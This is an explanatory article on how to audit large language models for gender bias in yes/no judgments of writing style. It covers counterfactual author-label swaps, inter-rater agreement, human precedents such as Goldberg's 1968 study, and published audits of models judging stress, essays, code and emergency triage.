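# Gender bias in yes/no judgments of writing style by large language models, and how prompt-based audits test for it

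## What is being tested, and what would count as gender bias

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can sort text as well as write it. A person gives the model a passage, asks whether it has some quality, and requests a one-word answer. Such a prompt might read:

> The writer is a woman. "Hi Sam, here are the March figures. Could we go over them before Thursday's call? Tomorrow at ten suits me." Is this text professional? Answer yes or no.

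The test then changes "woman" to "man", leaves the email as it is, and runs the prompt again. If the answer goes from yes to no, the email cannot be the reason. The change may still be chance, since a model can answer the same prompt differently on two runs. But if the answers keep changing with that one word over many emails, they depend on the writer's stated gender as well as the writing.

Language models can produce one-word verdicts cheaply, which is useful when there is more text than people have time to read. Researchers can use these verdicts to label thousands of posts or letters, employers to screen applications, teachers to grade, and platforms to decide which comments to hide. Language models also review code, either approving a piece of work or requesting changes. In *Gendered Prompting and LLM Code Review*, Janzen, Eroglu and colleagues (2026) had 59 people solve programming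 tasks with the help of a language model, then had models from four providers review the 97 usable solutions. Anthropic's models approved 84.6% of the women's solutions and 81.9% of the men's. For models from Groq, a company that hosts other developers' models, the figures were 52.6% and 36.2%, the only statistically significant difference among the four providers. Yet the women's and men's code had passed unit tests (automatic checks that a program does what it should) at similar rates. The study is a small pilot, and its 1,067 verdicts all concern the same 97 solutions, so they are weaker evidence than verdicts on 1,067 separate solutions would be.

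The judge model is the language model whose verdicts on texts are being tested. Its yes-rate for a group is the share of that group's texts to which it answers yes or gives its approval. The gap is the yes-rate for women minus the yes-rate for men, in percentage points, so the Groq result is a gap of +16.4. A positive gap can count against women, for example when the question is whether a text is boastful.

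An author cue is anything that signals the author's gender, whether a stated label, a name, a pronoun, or the style of the text. Style is a weak cue, at least in short technical writing. When Janzen and colleagues trained a classifier to guess gender from the prompts of 28 programmers, it was right 60% of the time, compared with 45% for a baseline that always named the majority gender. On prompts from their later experiment, the lead over that baseline shrank to about four percentage points. A label or a name is far easier to control and allows a counterfactual pair, in which the same text is shown twice with only the author cue changed.

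### Three questions under one name

People who ask whether a judge model is biased may mean any of three things, each with its own formula. In the formula for a single text, V is the verdict, 1 for yes and 0 for no.

Does the verdict on one text change when only the author cue changes? The comparison takes place inside a counterfactual pair:

*change = V(text, woman) − V(text, man)*

Zero means the cue did not change the verdict on that text. Any other value means the pair is discordant, with a yes under one cue and a no under the other. For a quality like professionalism, a discordant pair that is not due to chance is a fault, whichever verdict was right. Other qualities are more debatable. A joke about women drivers may read as self-mockery from a woman and as a jibe from a man, and a judge model that accounts for this difference is not obviously wrong.

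Do texts by women and texts by men get different yes-rates? Here the texts themselves differ, because different people wrote them:

*gap = yes-rate for texts by women − yes-rate for texts by men*

Is the judge model wrong more often about one group? An answer requires an outside standard of what the right verdict is, such as the majority view of readers who do not know who wrote what:

*error gap = error rate on texts by women − error rate on texts by men*

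Published work does not always distinguish unequal rates of favourable outcomes from unequal accuracy. *GenderBench* (Pikuliak, 2025), a suite of gender-bias tests, groups both under "outcome disparity". Both are worth measuring, but a judge model can do well on one and badly on the other.

Suppose, as an invented example, that careful readers judge 100 emails by women and 100 by men without knowing who wrote them, and find 80 of the women's emails and 60 of the men's professional. A judge model that makes no mistakes will answer yes to exactly those emails, so its error gap is zero and its gap is +20 points. Someone who looked only at yes-rates would conclude that it favours women. A judge model that answers yes to 70 emails from each group has a gap of zero, but it must have made at least 20 mistakes, answering no to ten professional emails by women and yes to ten unprofessional ones by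 men. If those are its only mistakes, its error gap is also zero, because the error rate is 10% for each group. These mistakes all count against women or in favour of men, which is visible only if wrong yeses and wrong noes are counted separately.

An audit that reports only the average gap between labels can also miss discordant pairs, in which the same email gets different verdicts under the two labels. Suppose an auditor shows a model 100 emails under both labels, and changing "man" to "woman" turns eight noes into yeses and eight yeses into noes. The yes-rate is the same under both labels, so the gap is zero, even though the verdict on 16 emails depended on the writer's stated gender. A model could produce this pattern by consistently applying a stereotype, such as favoring warm emails from women and blunt ones from men.

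The opposite case, which matters at least as much in practice, is a judge model that may ignore every label and still mark down one group's real writing because it penalises habits more common in that group. In the prompts that Janzen and colleagues collected, women used more personal pronouns and more modal verbs as hedges, and "can you" was the women's most frequent two-word phrase. A judge model that treated such phrasing as unprofessional would answer yes less often for these women than for these men, even without labels. Whether that is bias depends on the standard. If readers who don't know who wrote the text also find hedged requests unprofessional, the judge model's answers match theirs, though one may then dispute the readers' judgment. If those readers don't find them unprofessional, the judge model makes extra mistakes on women's writing.

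A discordant pair is the clearest evidence of the three because nothing about the text can explain it, but it only tests the cue that the auditor changed. A gap in real writing is closer to what writers would experience, but it is much harder to interpret. The error gap is closest to what most people mean by unfair treatment, but it is only as reliable as the standard used to identify errors.

### The human precedent

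Psychologists tried the label swap on people long before language models existed. The best-known experiment is Goldberg's *Are women prejudiced against women?* (1968). He took one professional article from each of six fields, cut it to about 1,500 words, and made two sets of booklets. An article credited to John T. McKay in one set was credited to Joan T. McKay in the other, and each booklet held three articles by "men" and three by "women". Nobody mentioned gender to the forty college women who read the booklets. They answered nine questions about each article and its author, on a scale from 1 (highly favourable) to 5.

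Six articles and nine questions gave 54 comparisons. The male name did better in 44, the female name in seven, and three were ties. Goldberg had expected the preference to shrink or reverse in fields that students associated with women, but the male name also had the better average in dietetics and elementary-school teaching. The differences were statistically significant only in law, city planning and linguistics. In art history the female name was slightly ahead, 23.10 to 23.35 on a total where lower is better, although the caption to those figures puts men ahead in every field. Writing style was one of the qualities on which the female names rated only slightly worse. The count of 44 out of 54 is weaker evidence than it seems, because every comparison uses the same 40 readers and six articles.

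Paludi and Bauer (1983), in *Goldberg Revisited*, repeated the design with 180 male and 180 female students, each of whom read one article, and added a third author, J. T. McKay. On the same five-point scale, John T. averaged 1.9 from men and 2.3 from women, while Joan T. averaged 3.0 from both. Oddly, given this large difference, the paper reports no significant overall effect of the author's name, but significant interactions of the name with the reader's sex and with the field. The results for the initials are more instructive, because readers inferred the author's gender from the topic when the name did not indicate it. Asked afterwards who J. T. was, at least 90% of the readers of the politics article said a man, and 85% of the readers of the article on the psychology of women said a woman.

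The average effect shrank as more studies accumulated. Swim, Borgida and colleagues (1989), in *Joan McKay Versus John McKay*, pooled the experiments that had used Goldberg's design and found a negligible average difference between ratings of men and of women. It stayed negligible when they accounted for the reader's sex and the year of publication. But individual results varied by more than chance would explain, so there could still be a real effect in some settings and none, or a reversed one, in others. The names themselves may be part of the problem, because readers also associate first names with age, intelligence and looks. In the older research on sexism, the chosen names tended to favour the men on all three.

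Later experiments also disagree. *Author's gender affects rating of academic articles* (Krawczyk and Smyk, 2016) asked readers to judge whether a paper had been published, which is close to a yes/no question, and rewarded them for correct answers. Readers said yes less often when they believed the author was a woman. *Do We Judge Fiction by the Author's Gender?* (Ivanski, Humphries and colleagues, 2022) gave students identical passages of fiction under male and female names in two preregistered studies, whose plans were fixed in advance. The studies found little preference for the male names, and most analyses in the first study gave positive evidence of no effect.

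Research on hiring shows that even the direction of gender bias can reverse. Moss-Racusin and colleagues (2012), in *Science faculty's subtle gender biases favor male students*, gave 127 science professors the same application for a laboratory manager's job under a man's or a woman's name, and the professors favoured the man. *Are STEM Faculty Biased Against Female Applicants?*, a registered replication with the same materials and a larger and broader pool of professors, found smaller biases that consistently favoured the woman. *On the trajectory of discrimination* (2023) covers 85 field audits, in which researchers sent employers a total of 361,645 job applications between 1976 and 2020 to test for bias. In mixed and typically male jobs, the preference for men had disappeared by 2009 and, if anything, slightly reversed. In typically female jobs, the bias against men remained steady.

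Auditors of a judge model therefore have no good reason to look for bias in only one direction, or to expect the same result for every kind of text. The human results also affect how to interpret the error gap. If the people who set the outside standard could see the authors' names, those names may have influenced their judgments, and a judge model that reacted to the names in the same way would look accurate. Hiding the names reduces this problem but, as the guesses about J. T. show, does not eliminate it.

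Language models are easier to test than students in one respect. Goldberg could not show both versions of an article to the same reader without revealing what he was testing, so he had to compare different readers. A model can judge the two versions in separate conversations, with nothing carried over between them, so each text can serve as its own control.

### Who the comparison leaves out

Most of these studies compare only women with men. Nine of the 14 tests in Pikuliak's suite do so, and he describes the suite's coverage of non-binary people as partial. Janzen and colleagues collected real prompts from 30 participants, including one non-binary person and one person of another gender, but excluded both from the linguistic analysis. This is understandable because one person's writing cannot support an estimate for a group, but it means the published comparison contains nothing about them.

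The gap has the same limitation, because it compares only two groups. A judge model could treat "the writer is a woman" and "the writer is a man" exactly alike, answer no far more often after "the writer is non-binary", and still have a gap of zero. With stated labels, an auditor can easily check for this by adding a third label, or a version with singular "they", and reporting a yes-rate for each. Names are less useful because few of them signal a non-binary author. With real writing, it is hard to find enough authors who have stated their own gender, and a sample that sorts authors into women and men by first name misclassifies everyone who is neither.

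## The five judgments: professionalism, politeness, empathy, self-praise and stereotypical content

Measuring an error gap or a base rate (how often a quality actually occurs in a group's writing) requires a standard for the right verdict. For professionalism, politeness, empathy, self-praise and stereotypical content, that standard comes from human readers, so it is less reliable the more they disagree.

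Raw agreement can mislead, because two people who answer yes to almost everything will often agree by luck. Researchers therefore correct for chance. The usual measure for two raters is Cohen's kappa:

*κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)*

Suppose two readers each call 80% of a set of emails professional. If they answered at random at that rate, they would agree on 68% of the emails (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If they actually agree on 84%, kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.5. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement at the chance rate gives 0. A weighted kappa counts near misses on a rating scale as partial agreement, and Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of raters. By convention, 0.4 to 0.6 counts as moderate and anything higher as substantial.

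### Professionalism

A text is professional if its wording and tone suit the work situation it was written for. The definition is loose because situations differ. A joke that suits a message to a teammate may not suit a letter to a regulator.

D'Agostino and Chen (2025), in *Modeling Professionalism in Expert Questioning through Linguistic Differentiation*, studied only the calls in which financial analysts question company executives about their results. Five people rated each of 250 questions, half from real analysts and half from language models, on a three-point scale. Shorter questions rated higher, as did questions that asked for an explanation or acknowledged the previous speaker. Long preambles and numbered lists of questions rated lower. D'Agostino and Chen conclude that readers associate professionalism with clear, readable language. The results better support a link with brevity,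 because ratings also rose with two readability scores that, in their usual versions, are higher for harder text.

D'Agostino and Chen note that the ratings varied, more so for the real analysts' questions, but they report no figure for agreement. They also did not test whether a model can judge professionalism. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash was 89% accurate at distinguishing analysts' questions from machine-written ones, a different task that they treat as a stand-in for professionalism. However, some features point in opposite directions in the two tasks. For example, acknowledging the previous speaker was associated with higher professionalism ratings but was more typical of the machine-written questions.

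Gender could affect judgments of whether a tone is suitable if readers find a brisk email curt when a woman signs it but efficient when a man does. D'Agostino and Chen did not compare authors by gender, so the earnings-call ratings can't confirm or rule this out.

### Politeness

Politeness has a better-developed theory. The linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson describe two ways of being polite. A speaker can reduce the burden on the other person, by apologising or asking indirectly, or build goodwill, by thanking or praising them.

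Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Sudhof and colleagues (2013), in *A computational approach to politeness with application to social factors*, used this theory to study the Stanford politeness corpus. It contains almost 11,000 requests between Wikipedia editors or between users of Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. Five people rated each request on a slider from very impolite to very polite, imagining that a co-worker had emailed it to them. On the politeness scale, where 0 is average, requests that expressed gratitude scored 0.87. Requests with "please" in the middle of a sentence scored 0.49, but those with "please" at the start, where it often introduces an order, scored −0.30. "Could you" and "would you" scored 0.47, while "can you" and "will you" scored 0.09. By these ratings, the "can you" that women favoured in Janzen and colleagues' programming prompts is close to neutral.

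The raters agreed mostly on the extremes. Among the Wikipedia requests, all five raters chose the same side of the midpoint for 62% of requests in the least polite quarter and 51% in the most polite quarter. In the two middle quarters they did so for 8% and 3%, close to the 6% expected if each rater had picked a side at random. Part of this difference comes from grouping requests by their average score, since a request that divides the raters gets a middling average.

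Work emails show similar disagreement. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) introduced POPQUORN, a dataset that includes 25,042 politeness ratings of 3,718 emails. The emails are messages from the archive of the energy company Enron or politer rewrites of them. The 506 raters were a representative sample of Americans, and their alpha was 0.43. Women rated the same email 0.04 points lower than men on a five-point scale. The difference between people with a college degree and people with only a high-school education was larger, at 0.15 points.

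Strict coding rules can raise agreement between annotators. In *Examining Gender and Power on Wikipedia Through Face and Politeness* (2024), two annotators who applied Brown and Levinson's categories reached a kappa of 0.69 on 100 utterances. An earlier scheme that draws on the same theory labels a compliment as agreement, while this one labels it as an imposition, because the speaker presumes that the other person wants it. High agreement between annotators therefore doesn't show that a scheme's rules match what ordinary readers mean by "polite".

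Models can do well on clear cases. In *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026), a judge model identifying politeness strategies matched the human label on 91% of 43 messages (κ = 0.88), but both researchers had already agreed on the labels for these messages. On 135 pieces of feedback about things like recitals and presentations, it matched 70% (κ = 0.59). It recognised all 31 blunt remarks but only one of 14 veiled ones. The human labellers had an advantage here because they knew the speaker's private opinion. "It was interesting" is easy to recognise as criticism if you know the speaker privately gave the performance 0 out of 3.

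Models can also be stricter than people. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) had 23 models with downloadable weights rate the POPQUORN emails. The models' average rating was equivalent to about 2.5 out of 5, compared with 3.3 for people, so such models would probably answer no too often if asked a yes/no question. The models matched women's and men's ratings about equally well. In *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments*, Sun, Choi and colleagues (2023) had found that seven of nine mostly older models were closer to women's ratings. The two teams measured closeness differently, one using the full spread of ratings and the other the average, so the difference between their findings may not reflect a change in the models.

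Both teams compared women and men as readers. A model could match women's ratings perfectly and still treat emails differently when women appear to have written them. It might, for instance, apply a higher standard of courtesy to women and mark down a plain request. If a model rates real writing by women and men differently, the gap could also be accurate. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues applied a classifier to a larger set of requests and found that female Wikipedia editors were generally more polite.

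### Empathy

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) defines empathic communication as acknowledging and responding sensitively to someone's emotions, experiences and perspectives to make them feel understood. Because this definition is about the words, a judge doesn't have to guess whether the writer felt anything.

Three experts, a group of crowdworkers and three language models rated 200 conversations in which one person shared a problem and another offered support. They used four coding schemes with a total of 21 questions. The experts' agreement with one another had a median weighted kappa of 0.58, but it varied widely by question. It was 0.77 for practical advice and 0.76 for whether the reply explored the other person's experience, both of which show in the text, but only 0.29 for whether the reply communicated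 an understanding of that experience. With examples in its prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with one another (median 0.60), and better than the crowdworkers did. It would therefore be better for an auditor to ask whether a reply invites the person to say more, rather than whether it is empathetic.

Training can also help raters agree. One of the four schemes, EPITOME, comes from *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support* (2020), in which eight trained crowdworkers averaged a kappa of 0.69. Kumar and colleagues found low agreement among their experts on two of EPITOME's three questions, which they attribute to unclear definitions.

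The stereotype that women are more empathetic can be stronger in models than in people. In *LLMs Amplify Gendered Empathy Stereotypes and Influence Major and Career Recommendations*, Dai, Ma and Wu (2026) wrote 12 one-sentence stories about a character who, for example, sees someone cry and gets upset or tries to comfort them. They asked 626 Chinese and Western adults and six models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Baidu whether the character was more likely a man or a woman. The models chose "woman" 91% of the time and the people 55%, according to the study's preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Empathic Gender Stereotypes* (2025). The models' figure was still 91% when they were prompted to answer as a woman, but fell to 67% when they were prompted to answer as a man.

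The forced choice probably exaggerates the difference. A model that only slightly favours "woman" can give that answer nearly every time, and Occhipinti and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions put most of their probability on one or two of five possible answers. Dai and colleagues also supplied the behaviour and asked for the gender, whereas an auditor supplies the gender and asks about the text. In an audit, a model that associates empathy with women might answer yes more readily to a woman's reply, or it might apply a higher standard to it and answer yes less readily.

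In another experiment, closer to a label swap, Dai and colleagues asked two of the models to rank 16 university subjects for a high-school student, changing only the student's stated gender. With English prompts, calling the student male cut the odds of a higher rank for subjects that require empathy, such as nursing, to 0.29 times the odds for a student of unspecified gender. Calling the student female raised them only to 1.19 times. With Chinese prompts, the figures were 0.52 for male and 2.70 for female. A stated gender can therefore change a model's answers where empathy is involved, though these answers are career advice rather than judgments of writing.

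*Gender Signals Sincerity*, a conference poster by Li, Yu and Wong (2026), gives more direct evidence about human readers. It reports that 299 Chinese women saw empathy about sexism as more sincere when it came from a woman than from a man. That may be a reasonable inference about the sender's experience, but the sender's gender should make no difference if the question is only whether the message acknowledges someone's feelings.

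### Self-praise

Self-praise is easy to confuse with boastfulness. A reader can show that a writer praises their own abilities or achievements by pointing to a phrase. Whether the text is boastful also depends on how much self-praise the situation allows, and a job application allows more than a thank-you note.

The research on gender mostly concerns self-promotion, which *The Effects of AI Assistance on Self-Promotion* (Koch, Kragl and colleagues, 2026) defines as strategically presenting one's abilities or performance to others. The paper distinguishes this from confidence, a belief that one may keep to oneself. Earlier studies it reviews found that women wrote more modestly than men, described their work in less positive terms, and promoted themselves less than men who performed equally well.

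Their own experiment did not clearly reproduce the difference. In 2024, 600 people in China took a maths and logic test, wrote a text about how well they expected to do on a second one, and rated their prospects from 0 to 100. They knew that a potential employer would see either the text or the rating. Women's and men's ratings did not differ significantly, although the difference was in the expected direction. Participants who revised their texts with a chatbot ended up with more positive texts but less confidence, so the tone of a polished application is a poor guide to its author's confidence.

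These ratings come from the writers themselves, so an auditor cannot use them to measure how much readers agree that a text is boastful, or how well a model's judgments match the readers'.

Research on backlash, the loss of liking that follows when someone breaks expectations for their gender, examines how readers respond to a woman's self-presentation. *Downplaying Femininity in Cover Letters for Male-Dominated Job Backfires*, in UCLA Anderson Review, describes research on cover letters that Joyce He and Sonia Kang published in 2021. In one of their studies, 402 students applied for fictional jobs, and 360 people with hiring experience judged the letters. The judges found women who used less feminine language, with fewer words like "supportive" and "committed", less likable and less hireable. Men faced no such penalty. But the women chose their own wording, so their letters may have differed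 in other ways too. Using fewer feminine words is also different from praising oneself.

If backlash against women extends to self-praise, a judge model that has learned the expectations behind it will label identical text boastful more often under a woman's name. It could also label that text professional less often. These two gaps have opposite signs, so an auditor who averaged them might miss the bias.

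### Stereotypical content

A text contains a stereotype if it attributes a trait, role or behaviour to people because of the group they belong to. "Women are naturally caring" is a stereotype regardless of who wrote it. A judge applies a stereotype when it relies on such a belief to reach a verdict. Dai and colleagues' story about someone who gets upset when another person cries contains no gender stereotype, but a model applies one if it concludes that the character must be a woman. A model's ability to detect stereotypes is not evidence that it avoids using them. It can recognise "women are naturally caring" as a stereotype and still rate a message as more caring because a woman signed it.

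Researchers have many human labels for sexism, a quality related to stereotypical content. Sexism concerns only gender, but it also includes insults and threats that state no stereotype. *The Effects of Demographic Instructions on LLM Personas* (Magnossão de Paula, Culpepper and colleagues, 2025) compared five models with human labels for 7,958 tweets. Three women and three men had labelled each tweet as sexist or not. The alpha between the women's and the men's labels was 0.477, although both groups labelled about 45% of tweets as sexist.

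| Model | Alpha with women | Alpha with men |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.415 | 0.371 |
| GPT-4 | 0.365 | 0.325 |
| GPT-4o | 0.228 | 0.191 |
| Mistral | 0.353 | 0.310 |
| Qwen | 0.378 | 0.345 |

Every model agreed more with the women than with the men, by 0.03 to 0.04, but the two groups agreed with each other more than any model agreed with either. Magnossão de Paula and colleagues call the difference between women and men a gender bias, but it could also arise if the men's labels were less consistent, since any labeller would then match them less well. The comparison concerns the gender of the people who labelled the tweets, not of those who wrote them. In *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias*, Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2025) analysed a later edition of the same data and attributed only about 8% of the variation in labels to demographic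 factors and far more to the tweets themselves.

The definition in the models' prompt matters more for an audit because it required a yes for tweets that describe or criticise sexism, as well as for sexist tweets. A woman's tweet reporting a sexist insult therefore gets the same yes as the man's tweet that contained it. If women write more often than men about the sexism they encounter, their yes-rate will be higher even if the judge model makes no mistakes.

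Gender words in a prompt can also change such verdicts when no real gender difference explains the change. When Occhipinti and colleagues told instruction-tuned models to judge how offensive a comment was from a woman's point of view, ratings rose by 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1, although real women's ratings were only 0.003 above the overall average. The direction of such effects is hard to predict. *Efforts to make AI inclusive accidentally create bizarre new gender biases*, a news report (Dolan, 2026), describes research in which popular models attributed stereotypically masculine behaviour to female characters too often, the opposite of what a traditional stereotype would predict.

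The author's gender may legitimately affect whether a remark, such as the joke about women drivers, is hostile. It doesn't affect whether the remark attributes bad driving to women, so an auditor who wants a discordant pair to count as a clear fault should ask about that instead.

### How disagreement limits a yes-rate

A yes-rate depends on the judge's threshold for answering yes. The original emails in POPQUORN averaged 2.8 out of 5 for politeness, and the rewritten ones averaged 3.6. Many emails are near the middle of the scale, so a judge that answers yes at 3 or above will have a very different yes-rate from one that requires a 4. Human readers do not agree closely enough to show which threshold is right.

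Error rates are also less reliable when readers disagree. Suppose each reader has a 60% chance of calling an email professional. A panel of five will reach a majority yes about 68% of the time, and two such panels will give the email the same label only 57% of the time. A judge model that matched the first panel perfectly would be wrong by the second panel's standard on 43% of emails like this one. If one group's writing includes more of these borderline emails, the judge model will show an error gap between groups even if it treats them alike.

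An author cue is also most likely to change the verdict on borderline texts. Suppose a woman's name makes a judge model slightly less likely to answer yes. The name will rarely change the verdict on an email that is plainly professional or plainly unprofessional, but it may change many verdicts on emails in between. An audit of 100 clear emails could therefore find no gap, while an audit of 100 borderline emails finds a gap of ten points. Auditors can show this difference by reporting results separately for texts on which readers agreed and texts on which they disagreed.

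Counterfactual pairs avoid part of the difficulty because an auditor can see that the name changed the verdict, even if disagreement among readers prevents the auditor from saying which verdict was wrong.

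## The same text under a different author label

A counterfactual design, which compares a judge model's verdicts within counterfactual pairs, has five steps:

1. Choose texts that a woman or a man could have written, including some on which readers disagree.
2. Write versions of the cue that differ only in gender, such as "The writer is a woman" and "The writer is a man", and add a version with no cue.
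3. Keep the question, the instructions, the model and its settings the same, and run each prompt in a new conversation.
4. Record every answer, including refusals and answers that are neither yes nor no.
5. Match the verdicts on each text and count the pairs of each kind.

Some texts fit only one label. If a post mentions the writer's pregnancy, the label "man" contradicts it, and a model may change its verdict because of the contradiction. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026), an audit of models that rank emergency patients by urgency, left 22 of its 9,368 case descriptions out of the comparison because the complaints, such as prostate problems, belong to one sex. A model may also be able to identify who really wrote a published text. In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini review ten research papers under invented authors' names, but found that it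 could identify who had really written six of them. They removed the real names and changed the titles and abstracts until it no longer could.

Missing answers can also distort the result. If a judge model declines to answer more often when a text is labeled as written by a woman, an auditor who excludes those texts will miss part of the label's effect.

For the comparison in the last step, let *b* be the number of texts that get a yes only under "woman", *c* the number that get a yes only under "man", and *n* the number of texts. Then:

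*gap = 100 × (b − c) / n*

*percentage of discordant pairs = 100 × (b + c) / n*

If 14 of 200 emails get a yes only under "woman" and six only under "man", the yes rate is 4 percentage points higher under "woman", and 10% of the pairs are discordant, meaning the verdict changes with the label. The other 180 emails get the same verdict under both labels, so they don't contribute to the gap.

Giving a model the same text under different author labels isolates the effect of the label. The topic, length, tone and mistakes stay the same, so they can't explain a difference in the model's judgments that recurs over many texts. The auditor also assigns the labels, so they can't be correlated with writing quality, whereas in a real sample they might be.

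But the design can't detect a penalty on a style that more women than men use. A stated label is also artificial, because people rarely introduce an email with "The writer is a woman". A model may recognise such a prompt as a test of bias.

### A yes/no test with a stated label

One test in Pikuliak's GenderBench suite comes close to an audit of yes/no judgments of writing. It uses Dreaddit, a set of Reddit posts from forums on topics such as anxiety, abuse, homelessness and relationships. Crowdworkers had labelled the posts for whether the writer seemed stressed. According to GenderBench's *Dreaddit* documentation page, the test has 3,553 items and presents the same post as the work of a male, a female or a non-binary writer.

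The prompt defines stress and includes an instruction to answer yes only if the writer is stressed and feels negatively about it. The label, for example "The writer is female", comes after the request for a one-word answer and before the post. The score is the highest of the three yes-rates minus the lowest.

GenderBench (2025) reports this difference for 12 models, ranging from 0.2 percentage points for Mistral 7B to 1.7 for Mistral Small. For Mistral Small, changing the label on 1,000 posts would change the number of yeses by only about 17. A model that ignored the label would probably still score slightly above zero, because Pikuliak used a setting at which answers vary from run to run, and the score is the largest of three differences.

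Agreement among the crowdworkers was only 0.47 on Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. According to the documentation, this makes it hard to know how noisy the results are. The low agreement matters less for the comparison between labels than for the error gap. If anything, it suggests that many posts were borderline, so a label had a real chance of changing the verdict.

The wording of the prompt may have helped keep the difference small. It repeats the crowdworkers' instructions, including to "let the text stand alone" and decide without additional context. A model that follows this instruction will ignore the label a few lines later. Someone who asks whether an email is professional probably won't include such an instruction. Some posts may also reveal or suggest the writer's gender, which makes the label redundant or puzzling. In Pikuliak's shortened example, the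 writer labelled male has just broken up with his girlfriend.

Other tests in the suite produced much larger effects. GenderBench converts every result to a scale from 0, for the least biased model possible, to 1, for the most biased:

| What the model does | What the score measures | Range across 12 models |
|---|---|---|
| Judges whether a labelled writer is stressed | Largest difference in yes-rate between genders | 0.002–0.017 |
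| Makes yes/no decisions about loans, tenancies and similar matters | Largest difference in yes-rate between genders | 0.007–0.078 |
| Plays a man, a woman or a non-binary person and names an emotion | Largest difference in how often one emotion is chosen | 0.021–0.078 |
| Decides who is right in a conflict between a man and a woman | Difference in how often each gender is found to be right | 0.126–0.635 |
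| Writes characters for given occupations | How closely the characters' genders follow stereotypes | 0.571–0.842 |

The scores measure different things, so small differences between them mean little. In the relationship conflicts, the models tended to favor the woman. That test requires the model to choose between a man and a woman in the same prompt, so a slight preference can decide many close cases. In the occupation test, the model has little information besides the stereotype, while in the stress test it has a whole post by one writer.

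In the emotion test, described on GenderBench's *Isear* page, the model has to imagine being a man or a woman, so gender is central to the task. The test's scores may also be larger partly because the calculation takes the biggest difference across a list of emotions.

A yes/no question about whether an email is professional is more like the stress test than the tests involving conflicts or characters, so the small difference in the stress test is the more relevant precedent. However, that test concerns the writer's state of mind rather than the quality of the writing. Pikuliak also cautions that most of his tests use a single prompt template, and that other wordings could give different results.

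These results are also old. GenderBench lists only two reports, from March and May 2025. The May report covers the same 12 models as Pikuliak's paper, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and no newer ones.

### A small gap can hide many changed verdicts

Because the stress score compares only yes-rates, it can miss discordant pairs. Young and Matthews measured both the average difference between women and men and the changes within pairs. They built 9,346 pairs of case descriptions from the records of a Boston emergency department. Each description gave an invented first name, an age and a gender, followed by the complaint, vital signs, medical history and medications. The second description in each pair changed the gender and replaced the name with one from the same racial group.

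Five models assigned each patient a level from 1, the most urgent, to 5. Young and Matthews compared how often the models placed women and men in the two most urgent levels, a split that works like a yes/no verdict. The rates differed by only 0.2 to 2.4 percentage points, but the two versions got different levels in 9.9% to 43.8% of pairs, depending on the model.

Part of this contrast arises because a move from level 3 to level 4 counts as a change within the pair but doesn't affect the share of patients in the top two levels. Another part comes from changes that cancel out.

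But gender did not cause all of these changes. Young and Matthews also ran the pairs after removing the name, age and gender and replacing "he" and "she" with "they". This should make the two versions of each case nearly identical, so most of the remaining changes must come from the model's instability. The ratio in the table is the number of changed pairs in which the woman got the less urgent level, divided by the number in which the man did.

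| Model | Pairs changed, gender shown | Pairs changed, gender removed | Ratio, gender shown | Ratio, gender removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.34 | 1.22 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 2.15 | 1.00 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 1.11 | 0.99 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.92 | 0.99 |

For Gemini, the identifying details seem to account for nearly all the changes. Its ratio of 1.22 without those details is based on fewer than 50 pairs, so it means little. DeepSeek, Mistral and Nemotron changed their answers about as often, or more often, when nothing in the description indicated gender. Young and Matthews conclude that all five models are sensitive to gender, because each exceeded a 5% threshold set in advance, but the number of changed pairs is weak evidence of this for DeepSeek, Mistral and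 Nemotron.

The direction of DeepSeek's changes is much better evidence. With gender shown, the woman got the less urgent level in about 8.2% of all pairs and the man in about 3.8%. With gender removed, the two outcomes were equally common. An audit that only counted changed pairs would have missed this difference, because the total was nearly the same with and without gender.

The version without gender is an imperfect control because it also omits the patient's age, and some cases may have become harder to judge without it. The only direct check of instability was a repeat run of 500 descriptions with Gemini, in which 0.4% of the answers changed. Gender can also be medically relevant, so a different level is not always a mistake. It is a much weaker reason for a different answer about whether an email is professional.

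### Essays and research papers

Teachers increasingly use language models to comment on students' writing, and a model's comments may change with what it is told about the student. In *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics*, Du, Borchers and Cukurova (2026) asked six models for feedback on 600 real essays. One version of the prompt described the writer as John from an all-boys school, another as Emily from an all-girls school, and a third as Alex from a mixed school, each with matching pronouns. The researchers converted each piece of feedback into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured the distance between the embeddings from different versions of the prompt.

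Feedback from GPT-5 mini, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B changed with the author label. Feedback from Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1 showed no detectable change. The distance between feedback for John and feedback for Emily exceeded that in a shuffled comparison by 0.007 for GPT-5 mini, 0.016 for GPT-4o mini and 0.030 for Llama. When Du and colleagues resubmitted 300 essays unchanged, the corresponding figure was at most 0.0003 for any model.

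The changes are therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but gender may not explain all of them. The name, the pronouns and the type of school changed together, and each version used only one name. Feedback that greets the student by name or mentions an all-girls school will differ in wording even if the advice is the same.

Du and colleagues also report that GPT-4o mini offered John more choices and gave Emily more instructions, but the evidence is weak. On their measure of language that supports a student's independence, John's feedback scored 28, Emily's 27.1 and Alex's 25.5. A simple preference for boys would not explain why Alex scored lowest. The samples also came from feedback that had already separated by gender in the earlier analysis, so they may exaggerate the usual difference.

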